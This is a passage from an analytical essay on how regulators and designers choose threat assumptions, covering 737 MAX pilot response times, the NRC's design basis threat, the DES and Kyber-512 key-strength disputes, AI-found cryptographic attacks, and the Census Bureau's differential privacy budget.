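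On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the captain began to correct the stabiliser about 12 seconds after MCAS had started to move it. The crew then used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was still nose-heavy, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived.

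A response time measures only how long a pilot takes to act. The Lion Air accident crew acted repeatedly without stopping the fault, and the Ethiopian crew took the prescribed step after the aircraft had become hard to control. Boeing had discussed repeated activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two activations without any correction made the control column too heavy to move.

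### Who could have objected

The FAA allows some Boeing employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, at least four of these authorised representatives wrote, reviewed, approved or received the documents that recorded the ten-second response. The committee's staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing could find no record of sharing the documents. Two of the programme's most senior managers said they had not known about the result.

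In December 2015 one representative, an engineer, asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS, and in June 2016 the same engineer raised concerns about repeated activation. Participants in a review meeting that month decided that other systems would also react to a single-sensor failure and that no redesign was necessary.

Within the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group was responsible for checking assumptions about crew responses. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains why this check was weak. The draft crew manual no longer mentioned MCAS, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully know about it. The agency also had very few human-factors specialists on its certification staff. The panel did not object to delegation if the regulator stays involved, but it found that the FAA knew too little about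 MCAS to assess it independently. It also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers. Even a well-informed FAA specialist would have had to challenge the agency's own guidance to dispute the assumed response time.

Boeing told the House committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor that triggers MCAS repeatedly, and had concluded that crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. According to the NTSB, pilots then reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left the rating unchanged, but Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments on the updated software. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News, which also reports that the rules did not require Boeing to disclose the ten-second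 result.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original certification had complied with the rules. The House committee's staff concluded from two crashes of a compliant aircraft that the rules were broken. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary disagreed and found the FAA's process effective overall, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said the finding dispelled the idea of a broken system, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. But the special committee also found some certification assumptions outdated. FAA head Steve Dickson thanked the international panel for its "unvarnished and independent review" and promised to consider every recommendation, according to AIN (2019).

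### What Congress changed

The NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to make manufacturers consider every alarm that a failure could set off. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, and the FAA (2021) planned to carry out all the 737 MAX recommendations together with it. Several of the Act's provisions concern how crews respond:

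| Subject | What the Act requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Manufacturers must show that their assumptions are realistic, using data or analysis and accepted science | Applies only once the FAA has issued rules after an expert review |
| Design changes | The FAA must write rules that make manufacturers reassess significant changes and give its staff the underlying assumptions | The FAA decides which changes are significant |
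| Pilots in evaluations | Manufacturers must use airline pilots with varying levels of experience | Manufacturers arrange this, subject to FAA approval |
| Alarms | New aircraft types must rank their warnings and help crews decide what to do first | Exempts applications made before the Act |

The first provision deals most directly with the four-second assumption, but it contains no number. The April 2026 text of the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* still gives the provision no fixed starting date. The duty begins the day after the FAA issues the rules, and the Act lets the FAA decide which of the expert review's recommendations need rules.

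Congress set separate requirements for the 737 MAX. Starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, every newly built MAX must have approved safety enhancements. Starting three years after that certification, no MAX may fly without them. The FAA still delegates work to company staff, but the law now defines interference with those staff, which includes threats, harassment and conflicting duties. The FAA must accept and review companies' reports of such interference.

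Manufacturers still propose the response time, decide which failures to simulate and run most of the tests. They would also like to write the method for checking the result. GAMA's working group agreed with much of the criticism and said that no guidance explained how to validate assumptions about crews. It recommended tests in which representative pilots face surprises and several alarms at once. The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop the method with help from industry, but the group proposed that industry develop it and that FAA guidance then refer to it.

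There are practical reasons for this, since manufacturers own the simulators and know how their systems fail, and the FAA was short of specialists. But Boeing's conduct after the crashes is a reason for caution. The Senate Commerce Committee's Republican staff found that during the MAX's recertification, when Boeing was under intense scrutiny, the company inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

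The ACAS X work suggests one way to depend less on the manufacturer's choice of response time. Jeannin and colleagues left the pilot's delay as a variable in their formulas, so a regulator who doubts the five-second figure can substitute ten seconds and see which instructions are still safe. A manufacturer could likewise report the longest delay its aircraft can survive with all the alarms sounding, and let others judge whether crews are that fast. For the tightening turn in Boeing's simulator, the limit was probably between four and ten seconds, and Boeing's own documents contained the results for both delays.

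## How the attacker is chosen for nuclear plants and for encryption

Nobody on the two accident flights was trying to defeat Boeing's four-second assumption, but attackers do try to make assumptions fail. A security guarantee holds only against the attackers in its threat model. A safe that resists a drill for the thirty minutes its maker promises will still open at once for someone who has learned the combination. AI companies' safety policies contain threat models too, but nuclear regulators and encryption designers have been writing them for about half a century. The nuclear regulators settled theirs largely in secret, while the designers of the newest encryption standards argued over theirs in public.

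### The attackers a nuclear plant must stop

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civil reactors in the United States. Its design basis threat describes the attackers that a plant must be ready to fight off, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. Each plant's owner writes a security plan against that threat, and every three years a mock attack force tests the plan. The mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and explosives in the design basis threat, so a plant can pass every test and still be unprepared for a larger attack. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the NRC had revised the threat. It wrote in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that a plant's ability to defend itself depends on how closely a real attack resembles the design basis threat.

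The NRC wrote its first design basis threat in the late 1970s. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear site, it added a vehicle bomb. After 11 September 2001, its threat assessment staff began a larger revision.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had very little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants, so its staff studied attacks on other targets. For each weapon or tactic, they asked whether terrorists had used it in stable countries or only in civil wars, how often they had used it, and how easily they could buy it. The staff chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger group because the authorities would be more likely to detect it beforehand, and concluded that several cells acting together, as on 11 September, would not necessarily attack a single plant. Intelligence officials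 told the Government Accountability Office that they had nothing to contradict this, but that they knew little about the threat to nuclear plants. The Department of Energy, which guards similar material, drew on similar intelligence but included weapons that the NRC left out.

### What the industry objected to

In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to federal agencies, the affected states and the industry, which the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) represents. They asked the industry what private guards could reasonably defend against and what it would cost. GAO compared the draft, NEI's written objections and the final version:

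| Item in the draft | NEI's objection | Staff's final proposal | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | So large a bomb was unlikely, and some sites had no room to keep it far enough away | Reduced to the size NEI proposed | Accepted the reduced size |
| Weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and another would cost up to $7 million per site plus up to $2 million a year | Removed several and kept others | Removed two more |
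| Employee who joins the attack violently | Up to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but accepted that screening employees reduces the risk |

There was strong evidence for the two weapons the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for leaving them out in the document recording the decision. In notes on their votes, one commissioner called them the weapons of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely, but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. The commissioners also reduced the weight each attacker was assumed to carry.

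GAO found the process generally logical, but objected that the same staff had assessed the intelligence while hearing the industry's complaints. They had made changes that the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. GAO concluded that this made the threat appear to be based on what the industry found feasible to defend against. It did not conclude that the industry had dictated the result, and the head of the threat assessment staff denied making changes solely because of industry views. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that the report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence".

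GAO recommended that a different NRC office consult the industry, and that the commissioners write down their criteria for what is unreasonable to ask of private guards. The NRC replied that it had consulted and drafted simultaneously only to save time after the 2001 attacks, and had since gone back to drafting first, which partly addresses GAO's complaint. On the second recommendation, the NRC denied that its decisions were arbitrary, and argued that detailed criteria could restrict its judgement and that the commissioners' votes explained their reasons well enough. But GAO had read the votes and found that different commissioners had applied different criteria.

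### Private guards and foreign armies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the design basis threat at the largest threat that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. A 1967 rule, written when officials feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, had already excused owners from defending against an "enemy of the United States". *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the public version of the NRC's revised rule, excluded attacks from the air for a similar reason. Stopping an airliner would take weapons such as air-defence missiles, which only the military may use. The NRC relied on the rest of the government to prevent such an attack and required owners to prepare measures to limit the damage.

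The standard limits the threat by what a plant's guards can do, and few people would want a power company to fire missiles at airliners. But terrorists have no reason to respect that limit, so someone else has to cover everything above it. Commenters asked the NRC to mark where the owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The agency answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and preferred to have everyone plan a joint response. Without a boundary, it is hard to tell whether anyone is responsible for stopping an attack that is too large for the guards.

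Commenters also suspected that the real limit was cost. The NRC replied that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and that it had not considered it. But its staff had asked the industry for cost estimates in 2003, and when the commissioners removed the two weapons, they ordered a study of how much it would cost to defend against one of them.

The public rule exists partly because of a lawsuit. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says that it and a Californian community group sued the NRC for revising the threat in 2003 without the required public procedure, and that the agency then agreed to follow the procedure. Congress also ordered a public rule in 2005. The NRC received 919 comments, about 820 of which supported shielding reactors from aircraft with a lattice of steel beams and cables or something similar. It rejected the shield but added cyber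 attacks to the threat, partly in response to comments. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the commissioners approved the rule 5–0 at a brief meeting without discussion. The groups sued again over air attacks and lost, according to ELR's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Courthouse News reported that the court held that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection".

### Objecting to a secret number

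The 2007 rule publicly describes attackers who may come in several groups, arrive by boat, be willing to die and have help from an employee. Their number, specific weapons and bomb sizes are in separate documents that only people with clearance can read. The NRC can change those documents without a new public rule if the changes fit the general description.

Commenters had to argue without knowing the current figure. Some wanted 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001, and others up to two dozen. The NRC answered that one official report had counted the hijackings as four attacks, and that the NRC's own number came from a statistical analysis of hundreds of attacks. Outsiders cannot check whether that analysis was sound or whether the number followed from it.

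The secrecy has a good reason, since a published number would tell attackers how many people to bring. But the secrecy did not affect everyone equally. The industry, which would have to pay to defend against a stricter threat, saw the draft and could object to particular weapons in it. People living near a plant had to rely on their state government or on auditors such as GAO, which also issued a classified version of its findings.

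In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed looser security rules. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) keeps the design basis threat but changes what plants must do about it. Owners would have to provide "reasonable" assurance of protection instead of the "high" assurance now required, though the commissioners said in 2016 that this change of wording makes no practical difference. The proposal would also drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let an owner rely entirely on the police if the commissioners approved. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. The NRC expects savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, nearly all for the industry.

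In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission presented the proposal as a shift from outdated, detailed requirements to "credible risks". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) called it an attempt "simply to save reactor owners money". In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he objects that guards would no longer have to prevent some radiation releases larger than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

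Small drones have also weakened the old argument about air attacks. Plant operators filed 67 reports of drones over or near their sites between February 2024 and March 2026, according to Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*. Five came within 100 feet (30 metres) of a reactor in Louisiana. The flights remain unexplained and may have been harmless. But stopping a small drone does not take an air-defence missile, so the NRC's reason for excluding airliners does not settle whether guards should be ready for drones.

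### Proofs about an attacker with a budget

Encryption has something much closer to a formal guarantee. Most modern schemes for exchanging secret keys come with a reduction, which is a proof that breaking the scheme would solve a hard mathematical problem. The proof shows how to turn any attacker who could break the scheme into a program that solves the problem. So if no fast program for the problem exists, no such attacker exists.

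Kyber, a scheme that lets two computers agree on a secret key, relies on the difficulty of finding unknown numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. School algebra could solve the equations if they were exact, but combining them also combines their errors, which soon grow too large to recover the answer. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, but cryptographers assume it is because they have tried for years to solve it quickly and failed.

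The proof also defines what the attacker may do. Kyber's attacker can send the victim specially made messages and see how they decrypt, but cannot measure the power the victim's chip uses while decrypting. The guarantee therefore does not cover a thief who attaches a probe to the chip.

The security proof also has to cover the scheme that people will actually use. NIST, the US standards institute, noticed that the proof for the first version of Kyber covered only a variant that did not compress the public key. In *CRYSTALS-Kyber* (Avanzi, Bos and colleagues, 2019), the designers maintained that compressing the key had done no harm, but they removed the compression.

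Some reductions are loose: the program built from the attacker needs far more operations than the attacker. Suppose that solving the problem takes 2^143 operations and that the reduction multiplies the attacker's work by 2^40. The theorem then rules out only attackers who use fewer than 2^143/2^40 = 2^103 operations. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein warns that many schemes rely on a common design step whose theorems are loose, without using larger parameters to compensate. He proved in *FO derandomization sometimes damages security* (2024) that the step reduces the security of two example schemes.

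No scheme of this kind can withstand an attacker with unlimited resources, who could try every key. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Choosing the key length therefore means choosing a limit on the attacker's resources.

### Fifty-six bits

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for a cipher to protect the US government's unclassified data. IBM offered one based on an earlier design with a 128-bit key. The Bureau consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and also decrypts foreign ones, a task that is easier when keys are short.

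An internal NSA history, declassified decades later, says that the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and compromised with IBM on 56. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. The committee also found that IBM had made the design decisions itself and had agreed that 56 bits were more than adequate for commercial use.

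The Bureau published the design for comment in 1975. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University objected that the key was too short. They described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, and estimated that it would cost about $20 million. Such a machine would need the following times to try every key:

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
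| 48 bits, the NSA's preference | 5 minutes |
| 56 bits, the compromise | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 7 months |
| 128 bits, as in IBM's earlier design | 10 billion billion years |

The Bureau held workshops on the criticism in 1976 and adopted the 56-bit key in January 1977. The key's defenders thought the machine would cost far more than Diffie and Hellman claimed. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 and used it to find a key in 56 hours.

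The NSA's involvement was not all harmful. IBM's designers had discovered a powerful method of attack, later called differential cryptanalysis, and had strengthened the cipher against it. They kept the method secret at the NSA's request until academics rediscovered it around 1990. For fifteen years, many outsiders suspected that the cipher's unexplained design choices hid a weakness, when they actually protected it against this attack.

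### Counting the cost of attacking Kyber-512

Large quantum computers could break the methods that most of the internet uses to exchange keys. In 2016 NIST therefore invited cryptographers to propose replacements and attack each other's proposals in public. NIST defined five security categories by comparison with older standards. To qualify for category 1, a scheme must be at least as hard to break as AES-128, the standard cipher with a 128-bit key. Categories 3 and 5 use AES with longer keys, and categories 2 and 4 use the difficulty of finding two inputs that give the same output in a standard hash function.

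This avoids having to guess how rich an attacker might be. But the comparison needs a common unit, such as gates, or elementary logic operations. NIST estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes about 2^143 of them. It also required schemes to pass the comparison under every measure of computing resources that it considered potentially relevant to practical security.

Kyber-512, the smallest version of Kyber, was close to the minimum required security level. Its designers estimated that the best attack would take about 2^151 gates, but considered anything from 2^135 to 2^165 possible. In 2022 a research unit of the Israeli army published an improved attack, estimated to take a little under 2^140 gates. Other researchers later disputed an assumption behind that estimate.

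NIST answered that the gate count measures only part of the effort. Searching for an AES key needs almost no memory, whereas the attacks on Kyber need enormous amounts, and moving data around in that memory takes time and energy. NIST concluded that memory made Kyber-512 about 40 bits stronger than the gate count suggested, or 2^40 times as hard to attack. By that estimate, an attack of just under 2^140 gates would take as much effort as one of just under 2^180, far above the threshold.

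The same factor of 2^40 appears in an estimate by Bernstein (2022), in *Improved Dual Lattice Attack*. He had helped design a rival scheme, so he had a stake in the result. In his formula, one access to a memory of N bits counts as √N/2^5 bit operations. With 2^90 bits, far more than all the storage on Earth, each access counts as 2^45/2^5 = 2^40 operations. The 40 bits therefore cover a single memory access, and the total number of operations depends on how many accesses the attack makes.

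Bernstein's *The inability to count correctly* (2023) accuses NIST of multiplying two measures of attack effort that it should have added. As a simplified example, suppose an attack has 2^118 steps, a standard rough count for Kyber-512, and each step takes 2^25 bit operations plus one memory access that takes as much effort as 2^40 bit operations.

- Adding the two costs within each step gives barely more than 2^40, because 2^25 is tiny by comparison. The total is about 2^118 × 2^40 = 2^158.
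- Counting all the bit operations first gives 2^118 × 2^25 = 2^143. Multiplying that by 2^40 gives 2^183, which counts the 2^25 in every step as if each of those operations needed its own memory access.

The correct total in this example is still 2^15 times the category 1 line, so the mistake alone would not disqualify Kyber-512. But it would shrink the margin from 40 bits to 15, and better attacks could use up the rest. Bernstein's *Structure of memory access in sieving* pointed to a way of organising the attack so that using memory takes less effort than NIST had assumed.

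The dispute was also about the rules. *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, an earlier objection on NIST's public forum, argued that a scheme that can be broken with too few gates fails category 1 under NIST's own definition, even if counting gates alone is a poor measure. *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, in which Bernstein pressed NIST to state the exact threshold, suggested that NIST was adjusting its criteria to keep accepting Kyber-512.

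In *Kyber security level?* (2023), another forum discussion, Mike Ounsworth wrote that the scheme's usefulness mattered more than agreement on how to count its bits. He had a point, because a machine running a billion billion billion gates a second would need about 44 million years to run 2^140 gates. Bernstein's concern makes more sense for a standard that has to last for decades while attacks improve. In 2024 NIST published the final standard with Kyber-512 still in category 1, but recommended the next larger version as the default.

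Parts of the open competition were also closed to the public. NIST consulted the NSA, and Bernstein sued for records under freedom-of-information law, later announcing a follow-up suit in a post (Bernstein, 2023). He does not think the NSA planted a back door in Kyber, but finds it more plausible that the agency is promoting schemes weak enough for it to break (Bernstein, 2023). This suspicion about motives is harder to check than the multiplication.

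### What objections achieved

The most effective objections in these cases came from the nuclear industry, which saw the secret draft and got the regulator to assume attackers with a smaller bomb and a shorter list of weapons. Diffie and Hellman correctly objected that DES's 56-bit key was too short, but the key length stayed the same. Bernstein's calculations did not persuade NIST to move Kyber-512 out of its security category. An open process lets anyone raise objections, but the agency in charge can still ignore them.

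Openness also helped because people who believed an objection could act on it themselves. Banks that distrusted the 56-bit key could encrypt their data three times with different keys, and many did. A company that doubts Kyber-512 can use a larger version. Someone who lives beside a reactor does not know how many attackers the NRC assumes, and could not hire more guards for it if they thought the number was too low.

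Publishing the assumed attacker is riskier for nuclear plants than for encryption. If the NRC announced that plants could stop eight attackers, a terrorist group could bring nine. An enemy who learns that breaking a cipher takes 2^143 operations still needs a computer that can perform them. Cryptographers can therefore publish their threat models at little risk, as long as the best attacks are also public.

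### Attacks found by AI in 2026

That condition became harder to take for granted in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme then under evaluation in NIST's post-quantum process. The model finished that work in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other attack sped up the breaking of a version of AES-128 that has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten.

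For HAWK, the open process worked as intended, because the weakness was found before anyone depended on the scheme. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the new standards were still being chosen. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Green, 2026) explains that other experts could check the HAWK attack just by running its code, which recovers keys from a weakened version of the scheme in a few hours. A modest speed-up like the one against AES is harder to confirm. A computer can check a proof of the speed-up, but human experts still have to check that the theorem describes the right attack.

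In a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that by December they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

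NIST's categories are based on the computing resources needed for the best attack known to cryptographers. If a better attack is known only inside two companies and an intelligence agency, everyone else's estimate of the attacker's capabilities may be wrong, and they cannot correct it. Withholding an attack gives people time to replace weak systems, but only while nobody else finds it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who favours careful disclosure, argued against slowing the research because no one can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

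## How the US Census Bureau chose a privacy-loss budget

The US Census Bureau had to decide how much an attacker may learn, whereas nuclear regulators and cipher designers decide how strong an attacker to guard against. By law the Bureau must keep people's answers confidential, but it must also give the states figures detailed enough for drawing voting districts. For the 2020 census it protected those figures with differential privacy, a formal guarantee whose main parameter, the privacy-loss budget or epsilon (ε), limits how much published data can reveal about one person. In June 2021 a committee of the Bureau's senior officials set ε at 19.61, after twenty months of public argument over trial data.

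### From a coin toss to epsilon

An old survey method shows how the guarantee works. Suppose researchers want to know how many people cheat on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the person tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who cheats says yes three times in four, and someone who doesn't says yes one time in four. The researchers can still estimate the overall rate, but a single yes is only weak evidence about the person who gave it.

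Differential privacy generalises this. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in only one person's record. A way of publishing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for any neighbouring datasets x and x′ and any set E of possible outputs,

P(output in E, given x) ≤ e^ε × P(output in E, given x′)

where e is about 2.718. In the coin survey the factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1. An ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, and an ε of 19.61 allows about 330 million. In a survey of one yes-or-no question, people could meet that second limit by lying once in 330 million answers, which would protect nobody.

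Unlike the encryption proofs, this guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or prior knowledge. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, explain that it limits only what attackers learn because a particular person's record is in the data. For example, if the statistics show that nearly everyone in a town is Hispanic, an attacker can still guess that a given resident is Hispanic.

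### What 19.61 means for one person

The Bureau counted the true answers and then added a random number to each count. It drew these numbers from a bell curve, which gave much more accurate statistics than the noise it had tried first. But bell-curve noise has no strict ε, because a very rare draw can always reveal more than any fixed limit. Abowd and colleagues therefore did their accounting in another unit, ρ (rho), and translated the result into an ε that may fail with a small probability δ (delta). A simple formula for the translation is

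ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ·ln(1/δ))

The final settings had a ρ of 2.63. The formula gives an ε of 13.6 for a δ of one in 100,000, and 18.2 for one in ten billion, the δ that the Bureau used in public. The Bureau's own conversion was slightly tighter, but its published figure is higher because it converted the budgets for people and housing separately and added the results. For example, the trial budget it announced in April 2021 was 12.2, but would have been 11.14 if the Bureau had converted the two together.

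The factor of 330 million is an upper limit, and the actual factor is almost always far smaller. When the noise follows a bell curve, the logarithm of the factor by which the counts shift an attacker's odds also follows a bell curve, with a mean of ρ and a variance of 2ρ. At a ρ of 2.63, the typical factor is e^2.63, or about 14, and it exceeds 22,000 in about one in 1,500 cases. The typical factor would raise the probability an attacker assigns to the truth about somebody from 1% to 12%, or from 50% to 93%.

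Those figures assume an attacker who already knows everybody else's record and is deciding between two possible answers about the remaining person, which would differ in every count the Bureau measured. An ε of 19.61 guarantees little protection against an attacker that well informed. It does not mean that the Bureau exposed anyone, because most real attackers know far less.

The guarantee does not cover some figures. The Bureau published state populations exactly, because they determine seats in Congress. It also published the exact number of homes in each census block, the smallest area it reports on, and the number and type of occupied institutions such as prisons. An exact figure has an infinite ε, and Abowd and colleagues leave these figures out of their privacy-loss accounting. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of the Bureau's algorithm, calls the algorithm's overall privacy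 guarantees "poorly understood".

### Twenty months of trial data

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee chose the budget. Demographers, state officials and tribes commented on the Bureau's plans but had no vote. Starting in October 2019, the Bureau ran successive versions of the algorithm on the 2010 census and released the results so that anyone could compare them with the published 2010 figures. It could not tune the algorithm on the 2020 answers, because the chosen settings would then have leaked information about those answers.

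| Release | Total ε | People | Housing | Largest factor, e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 400 |
| September and November 2020 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 90 |
| April 2021 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 200,000 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 19.61 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 330 million |

The Bureau divided the budget among more tables in the first two trials than in the later ones, so the rows are not strictly comparable. It also released a second April version with a budget of 4.5, according to its *New Disclosure Avoidance System Update Meets or Exceeds Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021).

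The April value came from an accuracy target. The Bureau's staff wanted the share of the largest racial or ethnic group to be within five percentage points of the counted share in at least 95% of areas. The target applied to areas with 500 people or more, according to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*. The staff then experimented for about five months to find the smallest budget that met it. As with Intel's limits on sideways acceleration, they chose the parameter for usefulness, and nobody first decided how much risk was acceptable.

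When the Census Bureau (2021) announced the final settings, it listed complaints from users who still found the April data too inaccurate. Some wanted better figures on race and ethnicity, or on how many homes were occupied. Others found that the algorithm treated small places differently from large ones, and diverse places differently from uniform ones. The Bureau allocated most of the extra budget to total population and to race and ethnicity, for areas larger than a block. It refused requests for nearly perfect block counts, which it said would make the protection unworkable.

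The algorithm worked down from the nation to states, counties and smaller units, adding noise at each level, which caused a particular problem for tribal areas. The Navajo Nation covers parts of many counties in three states, so analysts had to add and subtract many noisy pieces to get its total. Independent errors accumulate, so a total built from nine equally noisy pieces has three times the error of one piece. The Bureau had already grouped tribal land into its own branch within each state, but users found that accuracy there had worsened in the April version, and the Bureau changed the groupings again.

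All the complaints in the announcement were about accuracy. The trial data may have encouraged this, because a county planner could compare two columns and see how the noise had changed the county's figures, but nobody could tell from them whether a neighbour's answers were safe. Between April and June, the largest permitted factor rose about 1,650-fold.

The demographer Steven Ruggles objected to how high the chosen epsilon was. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he told News Center Maine. Republican officials in Alabama opposed adding any noise and sued, claiming that it would make the redistricting figures inaccurate. They eventually dropped the case, and states across the country used the protected data to draw their districts.

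By then it was late to change the method. The Census Bureau's *Preliminary Research into Alternatives and Supplements to Differential Privacy*, published days before the decision, warned that returning to older methods would take at least six months. The states were already waiting for their data, so users could realistically argue about the size of ε but not whether to use one.

### The attack on the 2010 census

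The Bureau based its case for differential privacy on an attack on its own 2010 data. It had protected that year's tables mainly by swapping some households' records between areas, and then published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks.

Overlapping tables can reveal the records behind them. Suppose one table shows that a block has three residents: a man and a woman in their forties and a boy under ten. Another shows that two residents are white and one is Asian, and a third shows that the only Asian resident is a woman in her forties. Only one set of three records fits all three tables. An attacker who has the residents' names, ages and sexes from a commercial database can add each resident's race.

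In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used a computer to reconstruct individual census records for the whole country from 34 sets of published tables. They reconstructed every record in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, and could verify this from the published tables alone. They then looked at 3.4 million people in such blocks whose combination of race and ethnicity was not the most common one on their block, and found that an attacker could infer it with 95% accuracy.

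The Bureau had earlier estimated that it could reidentify 179 million people. Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that countless sets of records fit the tables and that each would lead to different reidentifications. This objection is serious wherever several solutions exist, but the 2023 result concentrates on blocks where the attacker can verify the reconstruction. Ruggles and others had argued that the attack did no better than guessing. The 3.4 million people are good evidence against this, because guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block would give the wrong answer for every one of them.

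Outsiders can repeat the reconstruction, but only the Bureau can check the 95% figure, because that requires the confidential answers. Most of the researchers worked or had worked at the Bureau, and Abowd had led its switch to differential privacy as chief scientist. The researchers also report that the 2020 system withstood reconstruction-based attacks. This result is better evidence of practical protection than the ε of 19.61, though it covers only the kinds of attack they tried.

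### Errors in small places

The Bureau adds random noise to each count, and the typical size of that noise doesn't depend on the population. In the April 2021 trial, each county's total received about 2.5% of the privacy-loss budget for people, which was ρ = 1.05. The standard deviation of the noise was therefore 1/√(0.025 × 1.05), or about six people. Six people is a negligible share of a county of a million but 3% of a county of 200.

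Correcting negative counts adds a bias. If a block has no Asian residents, the noise is as likely to make the count negative as positive. The Bureau cannot publish a negative count, so it adjusts those counts upwards, which makes the published counts for such blocks too high on average. Because each state's total is fixed, other counts have to be lowered to compensate.

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods*, compared the new system with swapping and found similar accuracy overall. The errors were generally no larger than those from other parts of the census, such as missing people, but could be substantial for areas with few residents. McCartan told The Center Square (*Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues*, 2026) that using racial data to draw districts block by block can magnify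 the errors. The noise did not change how many seats each state got in Congress, because the Bureau added none to the state population totals.

### Publishing epsilon

The Bureau had kept its settings for swapping secret because they would have helped an attacker undo the protection, so nobody outside could measure how much the swaps had distorted the data. Differential privacy still works if everyone knows the method, so the Bureau could release ε, its division among tables and areas, and the source code. Critics could then object to a specific number. The trial data mattered at least as much, because few people could have told from an ε of 12.2 alone how much their town's figures would change.

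Companies have often been less open. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, had to reverse-engineer Apple's software to find its settings. Each piece of data a computer sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but the total could reach 16, and Apple renewed that allowance every day. For *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and her colleagues Kohli and Mulligan interviewed people who had built differentially private systems. They found no agreement on how to choose ε and called for a public register of ε values in which organisations would explain their choices.

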